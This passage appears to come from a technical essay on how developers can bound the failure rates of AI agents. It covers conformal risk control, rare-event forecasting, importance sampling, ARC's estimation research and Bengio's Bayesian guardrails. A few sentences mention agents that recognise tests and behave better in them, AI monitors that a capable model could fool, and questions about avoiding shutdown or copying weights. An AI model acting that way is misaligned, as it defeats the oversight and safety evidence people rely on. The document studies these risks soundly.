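The figure assumes that no death occurs. If the cars do cause deaths at about the human rate, estimating that rate to within 20 per cent requires observing about 96 deaths, which would take some 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Injuries are about seventy times more common than deaths, so the corresponding test for injuries would take a few million clean miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot demonstrate safety before release by test driving alone. At the time, Google's fleet had driven 1.3 million miles.

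Google's project became the company Waymo, which now runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, close to the RAND figure. It also reports that they had 82 per cent fewer crashes with any injury, and 95 per cent fewer with a serious injury or a death, than human drivers would have had on similar streets in the same cities. Its cars had about three of these more serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 58, a difference far too large to be chance.

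Waymo does not claim a result for deaths alone, because it considers the mileage too small. By the rule of three, even with no fatal crashes in 271 million miles, the upper bound would be about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, almost exactly the rate that Kalra and Paddock used for human drivers. But the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) describes three fatal crashes involving a Waymo, at least two of them before the end of June 2026. With two fatal crashes, the bound rises to about 2.3 deaths per 100 million miles.

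The Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of the three crashes. A developer might want to exclude such crashes, but the comparison would then favour the self-driving cars, because the human figure includes deaths regardless of fault. A safety specification for driving has to define in advance whether such crashes count.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) made its own comparison of Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers, using crash reports for 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind that people would normally report to the police, over about 50 million driverless miles. The researchers counted 64 such crashes for Waymo, but they had to judge from the reports which ones a person would have reported. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's crash rate was 4 per cent higher than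 that of human drivers. The researchers could not calculate rates for other companies, which do not publish their driverless mileage.

Both comparisons leave out freeways, which according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) account for 22 per cent of the crashes that human drivers report to the police. The newspaper adds that driverless cars often travel empty, so fewer people can be injured. Waymo replies that crashes in which an airbag opened also fell by 82 per cent, and that airbags open whether or not anyone is in the car. This seems a good answer for crashes in general, but it does not show how the cars would perform in snow or on a freeway.

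The driving record also combines many versions of the software. Waymo explains that dividing the miles among releases would leave too few miles for each one. The 271 million miles are therefore evidence about a series of related systems, and the current release has driven only some of those miles. Anyone who applies the overall rate to the next release assumes the update has not made the cars worse.

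Kalra and Paddock's conclusion has held up well, because most of this evidence came from carrying passengers rather than from tests before release. That was acceptable only because a single crash does limited harm and regulators can withdraw a fleet that crashes too often. A developer whose system could cause an irreversible disaster cannot collect evidence this way.

### A threshold for abstaining

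So far, the developer has measured the failure rate of an agent that attempts every task. Letting the agent decline some tasks or pass them to a person could reduce that rate. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), by Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues, introduced a way to set the threshold for abstaining so that the expected loss stays below a chosen target.

Suppose a monitor gives each planned task a risk score, and the agent abstains if the score is too high. A number λ describes how cautious the rule is, and at its highest value the agent abstains from everything. The loss on a task is 1 if the agent acts and violates the specification, and 0 otherwise. The developer collects n calibration tasks for which the outcome without abstaining is known, and counts how many violations V(λ) would remain at each level of caution. The method then chooses the least cautious λ for which

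(V(λ) + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α,

where α is the target. For example, with 10,000 calibration tasks and a target of one in a thousand, the developer chooses the least cautious threshold that leaves at most nine violations.

The extra 1 in the formula stands for the next task, which the method counts as a violation. If the developer already had the next task, they could choose the least cautious threshold that kept the average loss over all n + 1 tasks within α. Since the next task is no different in kind from the others, its expected loss under that threshold would also be at most α. The method's actual threshold is at least as cautious, because the method counts the next task as a violation whatever its outcome. More caution never increases the loss, so the expected loss on the next task is still at most α.

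The bound is valid even if the monitor's risk scores are worthless, but the agent then has to abstain from most tasks to meet it. The proof requires the calibration tasks and the next task to be exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order, but it doesn't assume any particular distribution of tasks.

The method still needs a lot of evidence to support a low target. Even if no violations remain, the left-hand side of the formula is 1/(n + 1), so 10,000 calibration tasks cannot support a target below about one in 10,000. A target of one in a million requires about a million tasks. With fewer, the only threshold that guarantees the target is the one at which the agent does nothing.

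The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the target is also an average over both the random choice of calibration tasks and the next task. An unlucky set of calibration tasks can produce a threshold whose true failure rate is above α. The failure rate can also be far above α for one kind of task, such as database migrations, if it is below α for the others.

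The loss can be something other than a count of violations. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023), which relaxes the exchangeability assumption, includes an experiment with a loss based on the word overlap between a reference answer and the best answer in a set, a common measure of how well language models answer questions. A language model could thus return more possible answers when it is less certain, to keep the expected loss low enough. A bound on this loss is of limited use for safety, since an answer can share most of its words with the reference and still be dangerously wrong.

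The original theorem also requires that more caution never does harm, which may not be true of an agent that works in several steps. Suppose the coding agent replaces a customer's file by deleting the old version and then writing the new one. If the monitor assesses each step separately, a lenient threshold lets the agent finish, while a stricter one might stop it after the deletion and leave the customer with no file.

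*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) describes Angelopoulos and colleagues' repair for such cases, which assigns to each threshold the largest loss at that threshold or any stricter one. This restores the guarantee, though the method may choose a more cautious threshold than necessary. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the guarantee depends on stability, meaning roughly that a single task has little influence on the chosen threshold. The requirement that caution never does harm is one way to ensure stability, but a developer who can show stability by other means does not need it.

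### What the calculations assume

All these methods assume that the tests are representative of the tasks customers will set. Suppose database migrations make up 1 per cent of the 10,000 tests but 20 per cent of the real tasks. The record then contains only 100 clean migrations, so the failure rate on migrations could be as high as about 3 per cent. In a million real tasks, migrations alone could cause 6,000 violations, instead of 300 in total. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that in 1993 nobody could use test results from one environment to predict reliability in a different one.

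The rule of three also assumes that the tests are independent. If the developer produced the 10,000 tests by changing the file names in 100 basic tasks, and the agent treats all the variants alike, the record counts as only 100 tests and the bound rises to about 3 per cent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* and *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) extend conservative Bayesian inference to tests that may be correlated. Conformal risk control needs only exchangeability, which is weaker than independence, but it fails if customers' tasks become steadily harder after calibration.

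The agent must also stay the same. A new version of the underlying language model, a changed instruction or access to another tool creates a system the developer has not tested. The old record is still relevant if the change is small, but the formulas do not show how relevant it is. The assumption also fails if the agent can recognise tests and behaves differently in them.

Finally, the bound assumes that every violation is detected. If the detector misses a random tenth of violations, the bound rises only from 3 to about 3.3 in 10,000. A detector that always misses a certain kind of violation is a much bigger problem. If it checks only for deletions, it will miss an agent that overwrites files with zeros, and no number of clean tests will reveal the mistake. A second detector helps only if it catches violations that the first one misses. Littlewood and Strigini report that programs written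 by separate teams for the same purpose fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, partly because some inputs are difficult for everyone. The one-in-a-million figure for the coding agent's two detectors may therefore be far too low.

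## Estimating failures too rare to appear in tests

If the coding agent violates its specification on six tasks in a million, it has a 94 per cent chance of passing 10,000 tests without a violation, yet a million real tasks will almost certainly include at least one violation. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) predicts this problem for language models generally, because people use them on such a scale that behaviour nobody saw during development is likely to become prominent after release.

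A developer can try to estimate the rate of such failures without waiting for them to occur. One method measures how close the agent came to failing on each test and extrapolates to larger numbers of tasks. Another tests the agent on dangerous tasks more often than customers set them and corrects for the difference. Researchers are also trying to calculate the probability of a failure from a neural network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, without running the network. Each method depends on an assumption about the untested cases. The resulting estimates may be too low, so they don't provide the upper bound that a guarantee requires.

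### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Language models usually choose each word at random, according to probabilities the network calculates, so the same query can get a safe answer on one run and a harmful one on the next. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), a study led by researchers at Anthropic, defines a query's elicitation probability as the probability that a response to it shows a given behaviour. A developer can't learn much about this probability from a single safe answer, but can estimate it by running the query many times. If the behaviour is giving one specific answer, the developer can calculate the probability directly from the model's word probabilities.

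Most of the risk often comes from a few queries. Among a million queries, the developer should expect one from the riskiest millionth, but a test of 10,000 queries will probably not include one. Jones and colleagues therefore use the values of Q(n) for small n to forecast it for large n, where Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches.

They first convert each elicitation probability p into a score that rises with p:

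ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, shows that under fairly general conditions the highest values in large samples follow one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume that their scores follow the type named after Emil Gumbel. The share of queries above a given score then falls exponentially as the score rises, which gives a straight line on a logarithmic scale. If one query in n has a score of at least ψ,

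ln(1/n) = aψ + b.

The method fits a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set and extends the line. In terms of the original probabilities, each tenfold increase in n divides −ln Q(n) by the same factor.

Suppose that the riskiest 1 per cent of coding tasks each have a violation probability of at least 10⁻⁸, and the riskiest 0.1 per cent at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved from 8 to 4. If it keeps halving with every further factor of ten, the riskiest task in 10,000 has a probability of about 10⁻², and the riskiest in a million about 10^(−0.5), or 32 per cent. Adding up the risk over all tasks gives about six violations in a million, the rate assumed above. The clean record alone could not rule out 300 in a million, so the forecast is much more informative, provided that the exponent does keep halving.

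To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries designed to elicit instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to predict the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 others, for two Claude models and the base models Anthropic had made them from. They mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little computation. For comparison, they also tried fitting a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

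| Forecast | Typical error when extrapolating the ten highest scores | Typical error with a bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst query | factor of 50 | factor of 240 |
| Share of queries above a set elicitation probability | factor of 6 | factor of 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer | factor of 20 | factor of 330 |

The first row covers all sizes of test set, and the other two are for 1,000 test queries. A minority of very bad forecasts accounts for much of the typical error of a factor of 50. The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the truth in 72 per cent of cases, and in 86 per cent when 900 queries were used to predict the worst of 90,000. The forecast was too low in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for the bell curve. That is too often for a developer who needs an upper bound, and Jones and colleagues list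 uncertainty estimates among the improvements still to be made.

The method also worked in a more realistic experiment, which involved sampling whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searching them for a key term. The forecasts correctly predicted 75 per cent of the cases in which a later query had an elicitation probability above one half but no test query did.

The experiment closest to an agent's behaviour used multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying the model's own weights elsewhere. The researchers varied the system prompt (the standing instructions a company uses to adapt a model to its product) and forecast the highest probability of a misaligned answer under any of these prompts. The average error was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the bell-curve method. When they averaged over sets of ten questions, the two methods did about equally well. The researchers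 caution that a model's choices in such questions may not reflect its behaviour when it can respond freely.

A developer can check these forecasts by hiding most of the test results, predicting the worst of them from the rest, and comparing the prediction with the actual result. This validates the line only within the range of the tests. Jones and colleagues tested extrapolations by up to a factor of 1,000 and suggest that reaching billions of queries takes only slightly more extrapolation on the logarithmic plot. That seems optimistic, because the line could bend anywhere beyond the data.

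The method could also miss a failure altogether. Suppose the agent violates the specification whenever a folder name contains a certain rare character, which happens in one task in 100,000, and never comes close to violating it otherwise. There is a 90 per cent chance that none of the 10,000 tests contains the character, in which case the ten highest scores would show no sign of the problem. The method assumes that rare failures are more extreme versions of near-failures seen in the tests. An agent that recognises tests and behaves better in them would also break this assumption. For a fully deterministic agent, every elicitation probability is either 0 or 1, so if no failures appear in testing, every measured probability is 0 and there is nothing to extrapolate.

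### Testing dangerous tasks more often

Importance sampling is an older statistical technique that makes rare events common in the test and then corrects the estimate for their added frequency. Suppose one real task in 1,000 has a project folder containing a link to an outside folder, the situation in which the gateway program's proof failed. Suppose also that the agent violates the specification on one in 1,000 of these tasks and never on the others, so its overall failure rate is one in a million. Ten thousand ordinary tests would include about ten tasks with links and probably no violations.

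The developer instead gives half of the 10,000 tests a link. The 5,000 tasks with links then produce about five violations. Links are 500 times as common in the tests as in use, so each violation counts as only 1/500 of a violation, and the estimated failure rate is

5 × (1/500) / 10,000 = 1/1,000,000.

The estimate weights each violation by the task's probability in use divided by its probability in the test. With enough tests, it converges to the true failure rate, as long as every task that can cause a violation has some chance of appearing in the test. This fits the weaker standard of Dalrymple and colleagues, who accept estimates of a bound that converge with more computation.

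With a limited number of tests, the developer still has to know which kinds of tasks cause failures. Suppose the agent also violates the specification on one in 100,000 tasks without links, which makes the true failure rate 11 in a million. There is a 95 per cent chance that none of the 5,000 tests without links shows a violation, in which case the estimate stays near one in a million. In most of the remaining cases, one such violation appears, and because it counts about double, it raises the estimate to about 200 in a million. Over many repetitions the estimates average out to the true rate, but any single estimate is probably too low.

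In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tried to find the dangerous inputs automatically. The work, from the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), used small language models with one, two or four layers. The models always chose the most probable next token (a word or part of a word), so all the randomness came from the input. The task was to estimate how often a random input would make the model output one particular token.

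Two of the four methods used importance sampling, which searched for inputs that bring the target token closer to being chosen and then corrected the estimate for the bias this introduced. The other two used extrapolation. They ran the model on random inputs, fitted a probability distribution to the scores it gave possible next tokens, and calculated how often that distribution would put the target first. Importance sampling was more accurate than extrapolation, and both did better than ordinary sampling. Researchers can run models this small billions of times, so they can compare the estimates with true frequencies.

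One of the extrapolation methods splits the model's final internal state into a part that favours the target token and a remainder, then combines the first part from one input with the remainder from another. With 10,000 inputs, this gives 100 million combinations. The method treats the two parts as independent. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), which studies the same problem for probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, points out that the method only ensures that the parts are uncorrelated, which can bias the estimate. For example, if X is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, X and X² are uncorrelated, but X determines X², so recombining them would produce pairs that never occur.

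Later work applied importance sampling to larger models. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, a 2026 conference paper named after the standard of 99.999 per cent, tests three language models on school mathematics problems generated from templates. The models make most of their errors on a small share of the problems, so the researchers repeatedly draw problems, see which ones the model gets wrong, and shift the next draw towards similar ones. They report gains of up to a factor of 156. They can correct for the shift because the templates determine how probable each problem is. Nobody knows the probability of a particular customer's request, although past records may show how common a broad category, such as tasks with links, is.

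*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, from the same conference, avoids this difficulty by keeping the query fixed and changing the model. The researchers create unsafe versions of the model under test and sample answers from them. Suppose an unsafe version gives a certain harmful answer in one run in ten, and the original would give it in one run in a million. Each time the unsafe version gives that answer, it counts as 1/100,000 of an occurrence. Both probabilities come directly from the models, so the method requires no assumption about customers. It could also supply the elicitation probabilities that Jones and colleagues need, which take a lot of computation to estimate when each query requires many complete answers.

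The correction becomes unstable for an agent that writes thousands of tokens in a session, because it multiplies together one ratio per token. A commenter on *predicting rare llm failures with 30 fewer rollouts*, a forum post about failures over complete runs of a model, discusses limiting how much the unsafe version may raise the probability of each token. Even if each token's probability can at most double, a 100-token failure could become up to 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) times more likely. The commenter suggests setting a limit for the whole run and switching to the original model once that limit is reached.

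Suppose the limit is 1,000, and the agent deletes a forbidden file in 10 per cent of runs with the unsafe version's help. The original agent must then do so in at least one run in 10,000. This is a lower bound on the failure rate, so it can show that an agent is too dangerous to release but not that it is safe.

### Heuristic arguments

A developer might instead estimate the failure rate by reasoning about the network's structure. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, study arguments in which someone treats quantities as independent, then revises the estimate on finding a reason they are not. They call an algorithm that produces estimates from such arguments a heuristic estimator. Their main open problem is whether any heuristic estimator can accept the intuitively valid arguments without accepting spurious ones.

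The earlier program that takes the forbidden action if it finds a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture shows how such an argument works. The search for counterexamples has so far reached about 4 × 10¹⁸, where about one number in 43 is prime. An even number of this size is the sum of two smaller numbers in about 2 × 10¹⁸ ways. If the two numbers were prime independently of each other, both would be prime in about one case in 1,800, so the even number would be the sum of two primes in about 10¹⁵ ways. The chance that there are no such ways, which would make the number a counterexample, is negligible, and it shrinks so fast for larger numbers that the program is almost certainly safe.

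The same argument wrongly suggests that every large odd number is the sum of two primes. If two whole numbers add up to an odd number, one of them must be even. The only even prime is 2, so at most one of the 10¹⁸ ways to split the number can give two primes. The number 11 has no such split, because 11 − 2 = 9 is not prime. For even numbers, taking odd and even into account roughly doubles the original estimate, which strengthens the conclusion.

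The main difference between a heuristic estimate and a proof is that a single overlooked fact can reduce the estimate from 10¹⁵ to at most one, while a valid proof remains valid whatever else people discover. The heuristic argument assumes that there is no unnoticed reason for the untested cases to differ from the default, and nobody can check every possible reason.

Heuristic estimates also differ from sampling. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, a 2025 account of its research, describes a network whose average output should be 0 according to a simple heuristic argument, but which outputs 1 on all hundred inputs tested. Sampling would suggest an average of 1. The kind of estimator the Center wants would count the hundred known outputs but still estimate an average of 0 for the remaining inputs, because it has no structural reason to revise that estimate. The Center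 calls reasoning from samples inductive and the estimator's reasoning deductive.

If an output of 1 meant a catastrophe, a developer who saw one in each of a hundred runs would be foolish to accept the second answer. The Center responds that there must be a short explanation for why a network always outputs 1, and that the estimator needs this explanation. Until someone finds the explanation, the sample is the better guide.

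The right explanation of a network can greatly reduce the number of samples needed. In the Center's example, an output counts as catastrophic only if three conditions hold, each with probability one in a million. If the explanation shows that they are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million samples, while observing a catastrophe directly would take about 10¹⁸. As with the coding agent's two detectors, the calculation multiplies probabilities and can be badly wrong if the conditions are not independent. If one input in a billion triggers all three at once, the true probability is a billion times the estimate, and three million samples would probably not include such an input.

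### Estimating without running the network

After the 2024 experiments, the Center turned from small language models to simpler networks, as Hilton explains in his talk *Low probability estimation*. Its new goal was to match or beat sampling. *Competing with sampling* states, only semi-formally, a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. Under this conjecture, every network has an explanation, no longer than roughly the network itself, that lets an algorithm estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as sampling does in the same computing time. An explanation could meet this standard just by containing the answer, so the Center requires accuracy on average over many randomly chosen questions about the network.

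A method that is only as accurate as random sampling would not be enough to estimate rare failures. If the failure rate is p, an estimate from 10,000 random runs is typically off by about √(p/10,000). For a failure rate of one in a million, that error is 10 in a million, ten times the rate itself. The Center expects its methods to be much more accurate than sampling on trained networks, because these have more structure to exploit.

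Mechanistic estimation has so far beaten sampling only on untrained networks. In 2026 the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reported results for the multilayer perceptron (MLP), a simple network that repeatedly multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of weights and replaces negative results with zero. The weights were random, as they are at the start of training, and the inputs followed a bell curve. The accompanying paper, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), gives the algorithm and the proof.

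The algorithm works through the network one layer at a time, tracking the averages, variances and correlations of the numbers in each layer. For example, if a number follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, replacing its negative values with zero gives an average of 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. This calculation uses no sample inputs. Further corrections from correlations among three or more numbers improve accuracy but take more computation.

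For networks with n numbers per layer and a fixed number of layers, the best version is faster than sampling by a factor of about n at the same accuracy, once n is large enough. In experiments with four hidden layers of 256 numbers each, it sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. The advantage was even greater for rare outputs. With the computing budget of N random runs, its estimates were sometimes within 30 per cent for probabilities a hundred times smaller than 1/N. A budget of 10,000 runs would then be enough to estimate a probability of one in a million, which is what the coding agent's developer needs. (The current code often takes longer than sampling in practice, because the researchers have not adapted it to the hardware.)

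Random networks, however, do nothing useful, and neither do the random programs that fall off the tape. Training can make particular correlations among many numbers important, and the algorithm ignores most of these correlations. The Center compares its result to the first step of a proof by induction. It expects the next step, updating the explanation each time training changes the weights, to be much harder. In 2025 it reported substantial progress, but no full solution, for networks with two layers of weights in which training changes only the second.

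In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Winer (2026) hopes the finished method will let researchers monitor training, record the structure that appears, use it to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure, and then train the model to reduce that estimate. They would not need to see a catastrophe first. Christiano, who became the Center's executive director again in 2026, calls the programme "an ambitious bet" in *Returning to ARC*. The Center has also opened its work on random networks to outsiders through a contest with at least $100,000 in prizes (*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*).

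Even a perfect estimator would calculate the failure rate only for a particular distribution of inputs, which someone has to specify mathematically. The distribution of customers' coding tasks is harder to specify than a bell curve. The estimator would also need a precise definition of a catastrophe. The Center suggests using other AI models to detect catastrophic outputs, but acknowledges that a more capable model could learn to fool them.

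A developer would have trouble checking such an estimate. The Center expects explanations to be as large as the networks they describe and possibly just as incomprehensible to people. It does not require the estimator to verify them, whereas a proof checker verifies every step of a proof. It hopes to guarantee that estimates are accurate on average over the random choices made in training. A developer could compare the estimates with sampling for failures common enough to count, and then trust them for rarer ones. That trust would again rest on induction, from the estimator's past successes to failures whose rates nobody can measure.

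## Bounding the probability of harm when the true hypothesis is unknown

A developer who cannot measure an agent's overall failure rate can still check each action just before the agent takes it and block those that look too dangerous. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proves that such checks can bound the probability of harm even if nobody knows which hypothesis about the world is true. The proof assumes that the checker includes the true hypothesis among those it considers and can calculate exactly how plausible each one is. Nobody can yet do this calculation for an environment as complicated as the coding agent's.

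### Three hypotheses about a backup

Suppose the coding agent proposes to delete a large, outdated folder inside the project. The deletion is harmful if a synchronisation service copies it to the customer's only backup. The checker uses three hypotheses. Under "no sync", no such service exists. Under "light sync", the service copies one deletion in ten, whatever its size. Under "heavy sync", it copies half of all small deletions and nine in ten large ones. So far, the agent has deleted three small temporary files, and all three are still in the backup.

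| Hypothesis | Prior | Chance that all three copies survive | Posterior | Chance of losing the folder's backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sync | 70% | 100% | 81.6% | 0% |
| Light sync | 20% | 72.9% | 17.0% | 10% |
| Heavy sync | 10% | 12.5% | 1.5% | 90% |

The obvious estimate is the average of the three predictions, weighted by the posteriors, or about 3 per cent. If the developer's limit is 5 per cent, the agent may go ahead. But if heavy sync is true, the customer has a 90 per cent chance of losing the backup.

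Bengio and colleagues compare the hypotheses to the members of a committee, one of whom has the correct theory. If that member is in the minority, a vote can approve a dangerous action. The highest probability of harm that any member predicts is a safe upper bound, but using it lets any member with an absurd theory veto every action. The checker therefore needs a rule that excludes implausible hypotheses but keeps the true one.

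### When the observations are independent

If the observations are independent and always come from the same distribution, the posterior concentrates on the true hypothesis as evidence accumulates. Suppose heavy sync is true, so that the service copies each small deletion with probability one half. A copied deletion multiplies the odds of heavy sync against light sync by 5 (0.5/0.1), and a surviving copy multiplies them by 5/9 (0.5/0.9). In the long run, the odds grow by a factor of √(5 × 5/9), or 5/3, per deletion. A single copied deletion also rules out the no-sync hypothesis, so the posterior on heavy sync approaches 1.

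For this case, Bengio and colleagues multiply each hypothesis's posterior by the probability of harm it predicts, and find the hypothesis h with the highest product. The bound is the probability of harm that h predicts. To see why this works, suppose that the truth already has the highest posterior. Because h has the highest product,

posterior(h) × harm(h) ≥ posterior(truth) × harm(truth).

The posterior of h is no higher than that of the truth, so harm(h) must be at least as high as harm(truth).

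In the example, the products are 0 for no sync, 1.7 per cent for light sync and 1.3 per cent for heavy sync. The rule therefore selects light sync and gives a bound of 10 per cent. This is enough to block the deletion, but it is far too low if heavy sync is true. The theorem guarantees a valid bound only after a finite but unspecified number of observations. It has the same weakness as the theorems about logical inductors, although Bengio and colleagues note that one can calculate rates of convergence under further assumptions.

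### When they are not

An agent's observations are rarely independent, because the agent chooses its actions based on earlier observations and customers change their settings. The posterior probability of the true hypothesis may then never approach 1, for example if another hypothesis makes the same predictions about everything the agent will ever observe. But it is unlikely to fall far below the prior probability, which is enough to bound the probability of harm.

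Let w be the current posterior on the truth. By Bayes' rule, after a new observation z,

1/w(new) = average(z) / (w × truth(z)),

where truth(z) is the probability of z under the true hypothesis, and average(z) is its probability averaged over all the hypotheses, weighted by their posteriors. To find the expected value of 1/w(new), we multiply by truth(z) and add up over all possible observations. The factor truth(z) cancels, and the average probabilities add up to at most 1, so the result is at most 1/w. On average, then, 1/w never rises.

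Jean Ville proved in 1939 that the probability of a positive quantity with this property ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. Bengio and colleagues explain this with a share price that nobody can expect to profit from. If the share had more than a 5 per cent chance of reaching twenty times its purchase price, an investor could buy it, sell at that point and make a profit on average. So with probability at least 95 per cent, the posterior on the truth never falls below one twentieth of its prior.

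Heavy sync has a prior of 10 per cent, so if it is true, its posterior will probably never fall below 0.5 per cent. The checker can therefore keep every hypothesis with a posterior of at least 0.5 per cent and use the highest probability of harm that any of them predicts. After three copies have survived, heavy sync has a posterior of 1.5 per cent, so the checker still keeps it, and the bound is 90 per cent. If the theorem's conditions hold, there is at most a 5 per cent chance that the bound will ever be too low for any action during the agent's whole run.

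In the example, the bound can fail if two more copies survive. The posterior on heavy sync then drops to 0.4 per cent, so the checker discards that hypothesis and the bound falls to 10 per cent. If heavy sync is true, five copies in a row survive about 3 per cent of the time, which is within the permitted 5 per cent.

Bengio and colleagues state the rule slightly differently. They rank the hypotheses by posterior and keep each one whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of it and all those ranked above it. The guarantee holds if α is below δ times the prior of the true hypothesis. They also give a simpler bound, which divides the highest product of posterior and probability of harm by δ times the prior of the true hypothesis. In the example this is 1.7/0.5, or 340 per cent, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 100 per cent.

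No tighter limit than δ times the prior holds in general. Suppose the true hypothesis gives the first observation a probability of 5 per cent, a rival gives it 100 per cent, and the two agree about everything afterwards. If the observation occurs, the odds of the true hypothesis against the rival fall to a twentieth of their prior value and stay there.

### How much evidence the rule needs

If the no-sync hypothesis is true, the checker still blocks the deletion until it drops the light-sync hypothesis, which takes 39 surviving copies in total. To lower the chance of failure from one in twenty to one in a million, a developer has to keep every hypothesis with a posterior above one in ten million. The checker then drops light sync after 142 surviving copies. By the rule of three, a claim of similar strength would require millions of clean tests.

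Learning was fast only because the three hypotheses left out every danger that small deletions rarely reveal. We could add a fourth, under which the service copies one small deletion in a million but every large one. If its prior were similar to that of light sync, it would stay in the set until about 15 million copies had survived small deletions, and the checker would block the large deletion until then.

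The bound applies to each action separately, unlike the conformal threshold described earlier, which controls the average loss over tasks. If the agent takes many actions, the limit on each one therefore has to be very low, because small risks add up, as they do with a per-task failure rate.

### Slot machines that explode

Bengio and colleagues tested their rules on a simulated slot machine with ten levers. Each lever has a list of ten features, each present or absent at random, and the machine has a hidden list of the same kind. The average reward from a lever is the number of features present in both lists, and some noise is added to the reward on each pull. The agent knows the levers' features and starts with equal belief in all 1,024 possible hidden lists. It learns from the rewards and tends to choose levers with a high expected reward.

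If a reward exceeds a limit, the machine explodes and the episode ends. The limit is roughly the average reward of the best lever, so an agent that seeks high rewards is also more likely to cause an explosion. An episode also ends after 25 pulls, or if the guardrail rejects every lever.

The researchers ran 10,000 episodes with each of four guardrails, which block a lever if its estimated probability of explosion exceeds a threshold. One guardrail used the average over all hypotheses, and two used the bounds for independent and for general data. The fourth used the true hypothesis, which the others did not have access to.

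At low thresholds, the cheating guardrail allowed almost no explosions. At a threshold of 10 per cent it allowed many, because 25 pulls that each carry a 10 per cent risk have about a 93 per cent chance of causing an explosion. The guardrail based on the average allowed no explosions at low thresholds. At higher thresholds it allowed frequent explosions and generally earned less than the cheating guardrail.

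The general bound's results depended heavily on α. With α close to 0, the guardrail kept so many hypotheses that it rejected almost every lever, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected a lever, and explosions were frequent. Taking more risks increased the reward up to a point, but at a threshold of 10 per cent, early explosions began to reduce it. At intermediate values, the guardrail performed much like the simple average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The bound for independent data was about as cautious as the general bound with a low α, although the observations were not independent.

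Each hidden list has a prior of 1/1,024, so a 95 per cent guarantee from the general bound requires an α below about 0.00005. The guardrail presumably rejects nearly everything at that level, so the bound may not guarantee anything at values of α that let the agent earn a reward.

In a separate test without a guardrail, the researchers checked how often the bound was at least as high as the true risk. For larger values of α, this happened much more often than the theorem guarantees. But for levers with a true risk of one half, the bound was usually too low when α was large. The high overall rate came from the less dangerous levers, where overestimating the risk matters less.

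### If the truth is not on the list

The bounds require the true hypothesis to have a prior above zero. Bengio and colleagues illustrate what happens otherwise with a fair coin and an observer who considers only two hypotheses, for example that it lands heads 60 per cent of the time or 40 per cent of the time. Each extra head multiplies the odds of the first hypothesis by 1.5. Sooner or later there will have been 20 more heads than tails, and the observer will be 99.97 per cent sure that the coin favours heads. Later, with 20 more tails than heads, the observer will be equally sure that it favours tails, and will keep swinging between the two conclusions forever.

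Bengio, in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, replies that the hypotheses could include all computer programs. A program of L bits could have a prior proportional to 2^(−L), which favours simple explanations but excludes none that a computer can express. This meets the condition, but it severely limits the checker. A hypothesis that takes 1,000 bits to describe has a prior of about 10^(−301), and the checker may discard only hypotheses with a posterior well below that.

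A complete description of the coding agent's environment would be far longer than 1,000 bits. Bengio and colleagues therefore hope for bounds that need only partial explanations, like the stories cautious people tell themselves about what might go wrong. They list finding such bounds as an open problem.

### If nobody can calculate the posterior

A computer can apply Bayes' rule exactly to 1,024 hypotheses, but not to all possible programs. Bengio proposes training a neural network to estimate the posteriors, so that most of the computation takes place before the agent has to act. A second step searches for a plausible hypothesis that predicts harm. *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* stresses that the estimates can converge to the true posteriors with more computing power, without more data, so a developer could make the guardrail safer as computers improve.

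The theorems do not apply until the estimates have converged. Bengio distinguishes errors by how dangerous they are. If the network assigns too much probability to a false hypothesis, the guardrail may block a harmless action. If it has the right hypotheses but slightly wrong probabilities, the developer can measure the errors and add a safety margin. The serious danger is that the network misses a plausible hypothesis altogether. Sampling from the network will not reveal this error, because the network hardly ever generates the missing hypothesis.

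He suggests searching more widely than the network's estimates indicate and including every theory in the scientific literature, so that the network misses only hypotheses that people have also missed. This might help with the toxicity of a chemical, but the literature does not describe how one customer has configured a backup, and facts like that determine whether the coding agent's deletion is harmful.

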